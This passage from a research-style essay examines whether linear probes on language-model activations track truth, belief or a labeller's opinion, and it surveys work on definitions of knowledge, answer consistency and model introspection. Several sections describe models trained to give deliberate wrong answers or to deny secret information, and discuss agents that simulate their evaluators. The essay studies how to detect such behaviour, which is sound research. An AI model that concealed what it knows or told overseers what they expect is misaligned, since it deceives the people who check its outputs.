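| An engineer would consider it correct | 100 | 0 | 0.105 |

Training favors the direction for the engineer's opinion, just as predictable mistakes favor the evaluation simulator in Theorem 5.1. If we remove the five mislabelled pieces of code, both directions have a penalty of 0.105, so we can't use the labels to choose between them. The choice of probe is then ambiguous in the same way as in Theorem 5.2.

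The problem returns in a milder form for linear probes, though. The agents in the theorems can be anything that earns the reward, whereas a linear probe can only follow a direction that the model's activations already contain. It can simulate the labeller only if the layer it reads contains a linear representation of what the labeller would think. This is plausible, since Farquhar and colleagues found probes that followed the opinions of a character in the prompt. But a researcher can look for such a direction, for example by collecting questions that people often get wrong and the model gets right, then checking whether the probe matches the common mistake or the correct answer. An agent that simulates its evaluator is harder to catch, because it can be detected only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong.

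Better labels move the probe towards the truth, which is what a factive target needs, but they can move it further from what the model believes. In the bridge example, labels from an expert who has counted the arches pull the probe further from the model's belief than labels from a careless labeller who copied the guidebook.

### Models trained to give wrong answers to Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested how probes generalize when their labels fit more than one description. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, the mistake was to make the first digit of the sum one too high, so models were trained to accept 37 + 15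 = 62 when the prompt named Bob.

They trained probes on prompts with Alice's name, where the labels fit both "this is the correct answer" and "this is what the model will say". Then they applied the probes to prompts with Bob's name, where the two descriptions give different labels. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable.

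To measure this, they defined the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the final layer. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method recovered 75% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions.

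The results are good evidence that a model's activations can contain the correct answer while the model gives a different one, and that a probe can find the correct answer. A probe on a middle layer does more than predict the next word. But the experiment doesn't separate truth from belief. The base models had presumably learned the right answers before they were trained on Bob's mistakes, and the training reinforced those answers for Alice. A probe that follows the correct answer in Bob's prompts might be tracking the truth, the model's belief, or what Alice would say.

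It doesn't test for a simulated labeller either. That test would need labels from someone whose mistakes the model can predict, but the probes in the main experiments learned from correct labels. Combining the methods would fill this gap. One could implant a false belief with synthetic documents, train the model to give a third answer when Bob asks, and have a labeller with known misconceptions label the training data, so that the truth, the belief, the output and the label all differ.

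*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge by how a model uses it, which avoids the need for truth labels. The researchers trained three families of models to rely on some piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A second model then had to work out the secret. The methods that did best in all three settings got the trained model to reveal the secret by having it continue from an opening the researchers had written, without reading its activations. For a belief that affects a model's behavior, a probe may therefore not be the best tool, and the behavior offers a check that doesn't depend on the probe's labels.

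### Understanding "know" when other people use it

Whether a probe's target is factive does not depend on whether the model understands that "know" is factive in a sentence such as "Mary knows that the shop is shut". *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called KaBLE to test how well models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is yes whether or not X is true. The later journal version covers 24 models, and according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer ones were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For beliefs attributed to a third person, their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen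 and Salim, 2026) repeats the first-person task on ten open-weight models with 18 different expressions. Accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt". Much of the problem was that the models checked the claim instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check it raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four expressions of belief. These results concern how models handle other people's beliefs, so a model could fail the task even if a probe read its own beliefs perfectly, or pass it without having any beliefs.

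## Justification and the difference between knowledge and a lucky true belief

A probe with a factive target can still accept beliefs that are true by accident. The model in the earlier example correctly believes that the town museum opened in 1931, but it got the date from a page about another museum. Most philosophers would say that the model doesn't know when the museum opened, because its belief lacks the right kind of justification. That justification depends on how the model came to hold the belief and how easily it could have been wrong, and truth labels don't record either of these.

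### Gettier's objection

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, an agent knows φ if and only if φ is true, the agent believes φ, and the agent is justified in believing φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes the label "traditional" as a convenient fiction, because the people who spelled out the analysis were mainly its twentieth-century critics. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

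In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and has no idea where another friend, Brown, is. Smith picks a city at random and infers "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", which follows from the claim about the Ford. In fact, Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence, so it does not seem to be knowledge. Nearly all epistemologists now accept that such counterexamples exist.

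The word "justified" can also mean either having good reasons for a belief or holding the belief because of those reasons. Suppose Ingrid ignores excellent evidence that a neighborhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons for her belief, but knowledge seems to require that she hold it because of those reasons. Similarly, a language model's training data may contain a hundred good sources for an answer that the model produces from a loose association between words. Labels for how well the training data supports each statement therefore wouldn't show whether the model relies on that support.

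### A language model that guesses right

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

Even if the model relies on Lindgren's name, this is not quite a Gettier case. A Swedish name is decent evidence of a Swedish birthplace, and it is no coincidence that Lindgren's name indicates the right country. A proper counterpart would be a hypothetical novelist called Kerstin Dahl, whose family has lived in Minnesota for four generations. Dahl was born in Stockholm only because her mother went into labor early on a holiday there. The model was trained on reviews of Dahl's novels but on nothing about her birth. It completes "Kerstin Dahl was born in" with "Sweden",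 which is fairly well supported but true only by luck.

As with the museum, truth labels cannot distinguish this guess from a remembered fact, because the sentences about Dahl and Lindgren both have the label 1.

### Reliability, sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis by adding to the justification condition or replacing it. Three of the best-known proposals are:

- Reliability: the process that produced the belief mostly produces true ones. The number of true beliefs it produces, divided by the number of all beliefs it produces, is at least some high value r.
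- Sensitivity: if φ were false, the agent would not believe it. In the nearest worlds where φ is false, □φ is false too.
- Safety: the agent could not easily have believed φ falsely. In every nearby world where □φ holds, φ is true.

A world is near if little would have to change to bring it about. If Dahl's mother had flown home a week earlier, Dahl would have been born in Minnesota and the model would still have answered "Sweden". The model's belief is therefore neither sensitive nor safe, which is the result we want. A model that had learned Lindgren's birthplace from biographies would do better, because if Lindgren had been born in Norway, the biographies would have recorded that and the model would have learned it.

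Reliability gives a less clear result. If guessing a country from a name is right for 96% of people and r is 0.95, the belief about Dahl passes. But if we describe the process as guessing the birthplaces of Americans with Scandinavian names, its success rate is far lower and the belief fails.

Sensitivity and safety have problems too. Most epistemologists reject sensitivity, partly because it implies that George can know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. If he were such a victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. Sensitivity also can't be used to test a model's mathematical beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Robert Nozick, who defended sensitivity, admitted that it cannot apply to necessary truths, since there are no worlds in which they are false. True mathematical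 beliefs satisfy safety too easily. Because 37 + 15 is 52 in every world, even a wild guess that it is 52 counts as safe. A researcher would have to test instead whether the same procedure gives wrong answers to similar sums.

Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that an added condition cannot solve the problem if a false belief can meet it. One can take a justified false belief that meets the condition and change the story so that the belief is true by luck. The same argument applies to a probe that detects some internal mark of good support, if the mark occasionally appears on false beliefs. In a world with the same training data where one of those beliefs happens to be true, the probe will still accept it, even though it is true only by luck.

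Timothy Williamson concludes that knowledge is basic and cannot be analyzed into simpler conditions. He explains evidence in terms of knowledge, holding that an agent's evidence is everything the agent knows. He accepts that knowledge requires truth and safety, but thinks we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can say whether their belief is safe. A researcher who agreed would have no checklist to test a probe against and could only train it on clear cases of knowing and not knowing.

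### Five definitions applied to language models

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

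| Definition | A model knows φ if | Philosophers | Computer scientists | Suggested test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | φ is true, and the model believes it as part of a closed and consistent set of beliefs | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed | Measure confidence in φ, in what follows from φ, and in statements that conflict with φ |
| Justified true belief | φ is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed | Trace φ to training text that states it, or check the model's reasoning for φ |
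| Basic knowledge | φ is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed | None recommended |
| Intellectual virtue | φ is true, and the model believes it only out of truthfulness | 62% agreed | 57% agreed | Trace φ to training text and show that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text |
| Useful prediction | φ and its relevant consequences are probably true beliefs | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed | As for true belief, but only for relevant consequences and with some tolerance for error |

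The true-belief definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Taken literally, this closure requirement raises the problem of logical omniscience, so Fierro and colleagues suggest testing a sample of consequences.

They illustrate the definitions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which said that platypuses are mammals, that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under the true-belief definition the model does not know that they are. Under the justification definition it does know, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also passes the test for useful prediction, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time.

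The first two verdicts are both open to doubt. Someone who says that birds fly is not denying that penguins exist, and "mammals don't lay eggs" may be the same sort of generalization. The explanation shows that the model can produce good reasons, but like the evidence that Ingrid ignored, they may not be the reasons behind the belief.

One limit of the survey is that its respondents volunteered through mailing lists and personal contacts. Another is that its questions did not mention closure, so the philosophers who rejected the true-belief definition may have had a weaker version in mind. Fierro and colleagues cite Williamson as the source of their definition of basic knowledge, but they drop the factivity axiom, whereas he holds that only truths can be known. The low rating for their definition is therefore weak evidence against his view.

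Most respondents in both groups preferred, or came closest to preferring, the justification and virtue definitions. A truth probe alone cannot test either one. It can supply the belief, but the justification has to come from the training data or the model's reasoning. For the virtue definition, Fierro and colleagues suggest a linear probe that detects whether the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text, which requires different labels from those used for a truth probe. Truth probes suit the definitions based on true belief and useful prediction much better, because a researcher can score φ, its consequences and its rivals, then compare the results with the facts. But these definitions count some lucky beliefs as knowledge, such as the belief about the museum's opening date, which is true along with everything that follows from it.

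Respondents also disagreed about whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 54% said that current models have no knowledge and 11% said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31% said that they have none and 34% said that they do. Asked about models in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said that they could have knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the answers about current models might be different today.

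### Measuring support instead of correctness

Three studies from 2026 try to measure how well supported a model's answers are, without tracing them to training data.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a weakness of self-consistency, which is how often a model repeats an answer when asked the same question many times. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8% when the researchers added misleading context. For example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the IMU in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after seeing other agents agree on Palis.

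Their alternative, neighbor consistency, also takes related questions into account:

score = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

Here f₀ is the share of attempts in which the model answers the main question correctly, and f₁ to fₘ are the shares for m related questions. If the model always gets the main question right and scores 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on four related ones, the result is 0.25^(1/4), or about 0.71.

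Xu and colleagues collected 2,000 facts, with about eight related facts each, and tested four models with around 30 billion parameters. Among the questions that a model always answered correctly, they compared the 35% with the highest neighbor consistency to the 35% with the lowest. When simulated peers introduced a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 11–19% in the high group and 23–29% in the low group, depending on the model.

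Neighbor consistency comes closest to the definition based on useful prediction, since it checks whether relevant related beliefs are also true. Resistance to pressure is a more doubtful sign of knowledge. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answer to newly learned facts whatever the surrounding context. The model averaged 60.6% accuracy under interference, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. They acknowledge that the same technique could make a false belief harder to correct.

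Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose measuring an answer's cross-contextual consistency, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. They put a neutral sentence before a question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they state that artists can release EPs at any point in their careers. They collect 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them. The consistency is 1 minus the distance between the two sets, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

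They tested 16 models on six benchmarks and another ten models on one of those benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC across the 16 models for separating correct from incorrect answers on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Cross-contextual consistency | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 |
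| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 |

The improvement over self-consistency is modest, and on the statistics questions neither measure is much better than guessing. Wu and colleagues call questions "brittle" if models tend to get them right but change their answers with the context. They call questions "biased" if models tend to give the same wrong answer across contexts, which shows that a stable answer can be false.

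In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured stability in the activations themselves. They took 4,411 facts and mathematical problems and varied the wording, format, context and language of each question, giving 76,766 queries on 16 models. At the last token before the answer, they compared the activations for each varied question with those for the original. They first removed the change common to all items, such as the general effect of switching to another language, then divided the remaining change by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. They averaged the results for each item to get d, and defined the item's latent state stability as 1 / (1 + d). An item scores 1 if its activations show no remaining change, and 0.5 if they move by that typical distance on average.

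Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was then tested on variations of the questions it had answered correctly in their original form, using types of variation that were not used to compute the stability score. Its accuracy was 83.8% on the more stable questions and 66.3% on the less stable ones. Larger models were not always more stable. Between the 14-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811, while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

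This score is hard to interpret as a measure of whether one stored fact stays in place. In nine of the 16 models, average stability on factual questions was below 0.5, so on average a fact moved further than the typical distance to a different fact. Adding the movement to a classifier that already had the model, fact type and variation type as inputs improved its AUROC for predicting changed answers by only 1.2 points.

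Shi and colleagues also copied activations from the original question into the varied one. In the last quarter of the layers, this restored the right answer at a rate of 0.87, compared with 0.07 when the activations came from a different item of the same kind. Late activations therefore carry item-specific information that affects the answer. But by that stage the information may just be the answer itself, so this result doesn't show what supports the answer.

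Both kinds of stability bear on reliability, because stable answers are more often right. Cross-contextual consistency also resembles safety, but imperfectly. Safety concerns nearby worlds, and an extra sentence in a prompt does not change where Lindgren was born. "Sweden" is still correct, so Wu and colleagues are testing whether the model could easily have given a different answer. The guess about Kerstin Dahl could pass that test, because her name appears in every version of the question. Neighbor consistency is more likely to expose the guess, since her name would not help with a question about the hospital where she was born.

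Data from Saynova and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem. They asked three models about invented people and kept answers that ranked among a model's top three for at least five paraphrases of a question. This gave them more than 8,000 examples per model of fairly stable answers that were not based on any stored fact.

Testing sensitivity would require changing the fact rather than the question. One could train a copy of the model on data in which every source gives Norway as Lindgren's birthplace. If the copy still answered "Sweden", it would be inferring the country from the name. If it answered "Norway", that would show only that the model's belief follows its sources, and one would still have to check whether the sources follow the facts.

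### Whether one activation reading can show justification

Two models could be trained on identical data in two possible worlds where the museum opened in 1931 and a page in the data says so. In one world, the page's author checked the town archive. In the other, the author made up a date and happened to be right. The two models have the same weights and activations and the same true belief. The first model got that belief from a reliable source, but the second model's belief is true only by luck. If knowledge depends on this difference, even a complete reading of a model's weights and activations cannot establish that it has knowledge.

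Internalists about justification reply that whether a belief is justified depends only on the agent's internal states, so the two models are equally justified and differ only in luck. But even on this view, the activations for one sentence may contain very little of what justification depends on. They do not generally determine how the model would answer a related question or respond to a challenge, because that also depends on its weights. A researcher can find out by running the model on more prompts, but the evidence then comes from many readings.

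A single probe reading could still be good evidence that a belief is justified, just as a blood test can show a past infection because earlier research linked certain antibodies to it. If well-supported beliefs produce a recognizable pattern in a model's activations, a probe could learn to detect it. Researchers would first have to find the pattern by comparing many beliefs whose origins they knew. By Zagzebski's argument, the probe would still accept some beliefs that are true by luck, unless the pattern never appeared with a false belief.

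### Telling recall from guessing

The best candidate for such a mark is the difference between remembering a fact and guessing it. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could test the virtue definition if they could tell the two apart inside a model.

Saynova and colleagues made a careful attempt, using GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They sorted completions into four groups:

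- Ordinary text, where the model is not completing a fact.
- Guesses, where the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but changes it when the wording changes.
- Heuristics, where the answer is stable but follows from a surface cue, such as the sound of a name.
- Exact recall, where the answer is correct and stable, none of the known cues explains it, and the subject is well known enough that the model has probably memorized the fact.

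To show why the sorting matters, they re-examined 1,209 facts from an earlier dataset, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Interpretability researchers had used these facts to study how models recall information. The model likely relied on heuristics for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it had probably not memorized the answer.

They then applied causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the subject so that the answer becomes less likely, then restores the original activations one position and layer at a time. If restoring an activation makes the answer likely again, that part of the network matters. For exact recall, the small neural networks in the middle layers were important. For guesses and heuristics, the ones in late layers at the last token were critical. This is evidence that models arrive at correct answers in different ways, and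 truth labels don't record this difference.

This work does not yet give us a test for knowledge. Causal tracing showed that the middle layers matter for ordinary text as well as for recall, although a separate analysis of how information moves through the network did distinguish the two. The tracing results are averages over groups, so they may not identify the source of any one answer. The sorting also relies on indirect signs, such as how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

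A bigger limitation is that all the examples of exact recall were correct, so they cannot show what happens when a model recalls something false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) addresses this by distinguishing between false answers that have no basis in what a model has learned and false answers that come from misleading associations in its training data. The model processes the second kind much as it processes recalled truths. The study concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true.

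This seems to conflict with the finding that heuristics look different from recall, but the two results may concern different associations. A model can guess from the sound of an unfamiliar name without any information about the person. A model that places a musician's birth in the city where the musician became famous uses something it learned about that musician, which could look much more like recall.

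A recall detector would therefore help with only some kinds of luck. It might tell the guess about Dahl from a recalled fact about Lindgren. But it would probably accept the museum's opening date and the guidebook's count of the arches, because the model recalls both, even though the date comes from a page about the wrong museum. To rule these out, a researcher would have to trace each belief to particular documents and check whether they are about the right subject and come from a reliable source. This is slow, but a recall detector could save some of the work by identifying answers with no stored fact to trace.

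## Introspection and whether a model believes that it believes

The introspection conditions (axioms 4 and 5) concern what an agent can tell about its own beliefs and knowledge. They matter here because researchers often use probes on models whose self-reports are unreliable. For example, a recall detector could show a researcher whether a model remembers a fact or is guessing, even if the model can't tell. If belief required introspection, no model could hold a belief without realising it, so there would be no such beliefs for a probe to find.

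### Introspection for knowledge and for belief

The conditions are more plausible for belief than for knowledge. To keep the two apart, we write Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". (This K is an operator, not the closure axiom of the same name.)

| | Positive introspection | Negative introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Bφ → BBφ | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ |
| Knowledge | Kφ → KKφ | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ |

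Negative introspection for knowledge is the hardest to defend. The model that trusts the guidebook can't know that it lacks knowledge here, and introspection wouldn't help, because its mistake is about the bridge. Negative introspection for belief avoids this problem, because whether the model believes there are five arches doesn't depend on how many there are.

In 1962, Hintikka defended positive introspection for a demanding sense of "know", in which someone who knows φ has grounds so strong that no further information would give them reason to abandon φ. On this view, they can also rule out every possibility in which they lack that knowledge, so knowing φ amounts to knowing that one knows it. The argument doesn't depend on any ability to look inward, so Hintikka could accept it and still reject negative introspection.

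### Williamson's margin for error

Williamson argued that positive introspection fails for anyone whose knowledge is inexact. Suppose Ana looks at a distant tree that is 600 cm tall. She knows that it isn't 100 cm tall, but she can't judge heights to the nearest centimetre. So if the tree were 101 cm tall, she wouldn't know that it isn't 100 cm tall, and the same goes for every other pair of neighbouring heights. Ana knows this about her eyesight.

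1. Ana knows that the tree isn't 100 cm tall.
2. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows this.
3. She also knows that if the tree were 101 cm tall, she wouldn't know that it isn't 100 cm tall.
4. By closure, she knows that the tree isn't 101 cm tall.

Repeating this reasoning 499 more times implies that Ana knows the tree isn't 600 cm tall. But it is 600 cm tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson concludes that we should give up positive introspection. One could reject closure instead, since a little doubt at each of 500 steps adds up to a lot. But if Ana's judgement is accurate only to within 50 cm, the same argument takes just 10 steps.

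Positive introspection can fail in a possible-worlds model. Suppose a tree is 600 cm tall and Ana can rule out only heights more than 50 cm from the real one. Heights from 550 to 650 cm stay open, so she knows that the tree is at least 550 cm tall. But if it were exactly 550 cm tall, heights down to 500 cm would be open and she wouldn't know this, so she doesn't know that she knows it. Each added "she knows that" requires another 50 cm between the real height and the stated minimum. "The tree is at least 100 cm tall" leaves a gap of 500 cm, so it stays true with ten of them in front but not with eleven.

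The same thing can happen to belief if it depends on a cut-off. Suppose a model believes whatever it gives a credence of at least 0.9, and can detect its own credences only to within 0.05. If its credence in φ is 0.92, it believes φ but can't rule out that its credence is 0.87. A failure of introspection is to be expected this close to the cut-off, but a failure at 0.99 would need another explanation.

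### Stalnaker's logic of knowledge and belief

Robert Stalnaker proposed a logic in which agents can be wrong about what they know but not about what they believe. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* sets it out. Knowledge obeys S4, which includes positive introspection, and five principles govern belief:

| Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Nobody believes both φ and not-φ. |
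| Kφ → Bφ | Whoever knows φ believes it. |
| Bφ → KBφ | Whoever believes φ knows that they believe it. |
| ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | Whoever doesn't believe φ knows that they don't. |
| Bφ → BKφ | Whoever believes φ believes that they know it. |

The last principle is the most controversial, because it makes belief close to complete conviction. It is also one of the assumptions from which Kraus and Lehmann derived that every belief is knowledge. Stalnaker avoids that conclusion by rejecting negative introspection for knowledge.

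In this logic, an agent believes φ exactly when it doesn't know that it fails to know φ (Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ). For the left-to-right half, if the agent believes φ, then by the last principle it believes that it knows φ. By consistency, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. Since it believes everything it knows, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. This fits the model with the guidebook, which takes itself to know the number of arches and knows nothing that counts against this.

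Belief in this logic obeys exactly KD45. If we drop positive introspection for knowledge, as Williamson recommends, the effect on belief depends on what else we keep:

- If we keep the five principles, belief still obeys KD45. Its introspection comes from the third and fourth rows of the table, which say nothing about knowing that one knows.
- If we instead define belief as ¬K¬Kφ and keep only its consistency, belief loses both positive and negative introspection. An agent can even believe φ and believe ψ without believing "φ and ψ". But it still can't believe "φ, and I don't believe φ".

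We can't use Stalnaker's logic to determine whether a language model has introspection, because the logic's five principles assume that agents have direct access to their own beliefs. Little of the logic remains without that assumption.

### Approximate self-knowledge in logical induction

Introspection can also come in degrees. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. The paper treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the credence as the share's price. The prices must not allow any efficient trading strategy with limited risk to make unlimited profits.

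Some of these sentences are about the prices themselves. Suppose the price of φ is $0.70, but a share in "the price of φ today is between $0.60 and $0.80" costs only $0.40. Traders who noticed such mistakes could keep profiting from them, so the algorithm has to learn what its own credences are.

The introspection theorem makes this precise for any sequence of sentences, one per day, that a program can efficiently write out. Take the claim "my credence in today's sentence is between 0.6 and 0.8", with a margin of 0.01 around each limit:

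- If the credence is 0.70, well inside the limits, the algorithm is nearly certain of the claim.
- If the credence is 0.85, well outside them, the algorithm gives the claim almost no credence.
- If the credence is 0.605, inside the margin, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The margin and the remaining error both shrink towards zero as the days pass.

The margin lets the algorithm avoid a self-reference paradox. Consider the sentence "Today, my credence in this sentence is below 0.8." A reasoner with a credence of 0.9 and exact self-knowledge would see that the sentence is false and drop its credence to 0. But that would make the sentence true, so its credence should rise to 1, and no credence is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm's credence approaches 0.8 so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. They compare this to a friend with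 a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim less than 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow.

Yes-or-no belief has no such margin, which is why Löb's theorem causes so much trouble for it. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Nothing suggests that a language model meets their criterion. For probes, the useful idea is that a fair test of introspection should allow for error near the cut-off.

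### Turning the axiom into a test

A researcher could test introspection by scoring φ and "I believe φ" with the same probe. Under KD45, the probe should accept both or neither. By positive introspection, an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. For the converse, suppose an agent believes that it believes φ but doesn't believe φ. By negative introspection, it also believes that it doesn't believe φ, and consistency rules out holding both of these beliefs about itself.

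The two scores shouldn't simply be equal, though. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9 and the scores are credences.

| φ | Score for φ | "I believe φ", with introspection | "I believe φ", if the probe ignores "I believe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.97 | Near 1 | 0.97 |
| The Milky Way has an even number of stars | 0.50 | Near 0 | 0.50 |
| Paris is in Australia | 0.03 | Near 0 | 0.03 |

The sentence about the stars is the most useful test, because a model with no opinion on it should be confident that it has no opinion. On settled facts, a probe would pass the test even if it ignored the words "I believe".

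The test is hard to apply because truth probes are seldom trained on sentences about belief, and labelling "I believe φ" as true or false requires knowing what the model believes, which is what the probe is meant to measure. The word "I" in a text also need not refer to the model. Passing the test wouldn't show that the model had examined itself, since it could evaluate φ and classify "I believe φ" as true whenever it classifies φ as true. Some philosophers think people find out what they believe in this way.

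### What existing experiments measure

Experiments on models' self-knowledge have mostly not tested whether models know what they believe. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to estimate the probability that their own answers were correct. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Large models did both fairly well, though the trained predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. These estimates concern knowledge rather than belief. For example, the model with the guidebook should predict that it will answer the question about the arches correctly, and it would be wrong about what it knows but not about what it believes.

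Later work has concentrated on privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but others have to infer. It also describes a model that seemed to have such access because it correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is. Follow-up work found that the model's reports tracked the style of the text rather than the setting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. A model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than other models can, but models' judgements about grammar match their own probabilities no better than they match other models'. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models describe themselves very consistently, but the descriptions fit other models about as well.

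The experiment closest to the axiom is by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models a question with a false hint, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured each answer's dominance as the share of layers and steps at which they could decode it from the model's activations. They sorted these scores into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from 30 examples. Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

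Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that predicting how dominant an answer is doesn't require access to the model's beliefs. They trained linear probes only on the initial vectors for two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. These probes matched or beat the models' own predictions. An answer's dominance may depend largely on how common the names are, so a model could predict it without monitoring anything.

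Experiments that change the activations directly avoid this problem, because the text contains no clue to the change. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added a vector for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this on open models and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition as well. When the options included "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only detect that something is unusual.

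Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't translate it directly into an answer. They altered the activations at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked three models which token was affected. On average, the models located the change 44% to 66% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Singh and colleagues also require an internal state that represents something about another internal state. This stricter standard is closer to BBφ, the belief that one believes φ. A simple detector that responds whenever activations get too large could report changes reliably without representing any belief.

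*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel et al., 2026) compared a model's reports with a probe's predictions on the same trials. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a large vector to its activations at one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence, and a linear probe predicted it from the model's activation just before it answered.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
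|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

For most of this training, a probe could detect something about the model's state that the model could not reliably report. The size of this gap depends on the setup, since the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the team injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. The location of a planted disturbance is also much simpler than a belief, and even a network with random weights carries some trace of it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found a similar delay in a different task, where faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training and then emerged suddenly.

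According to *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to report an internal signal correctly without the reports depending on that signal. Changing the signal during training, so that the correct report changes with it, makes this less likely.

### Moore's paradox

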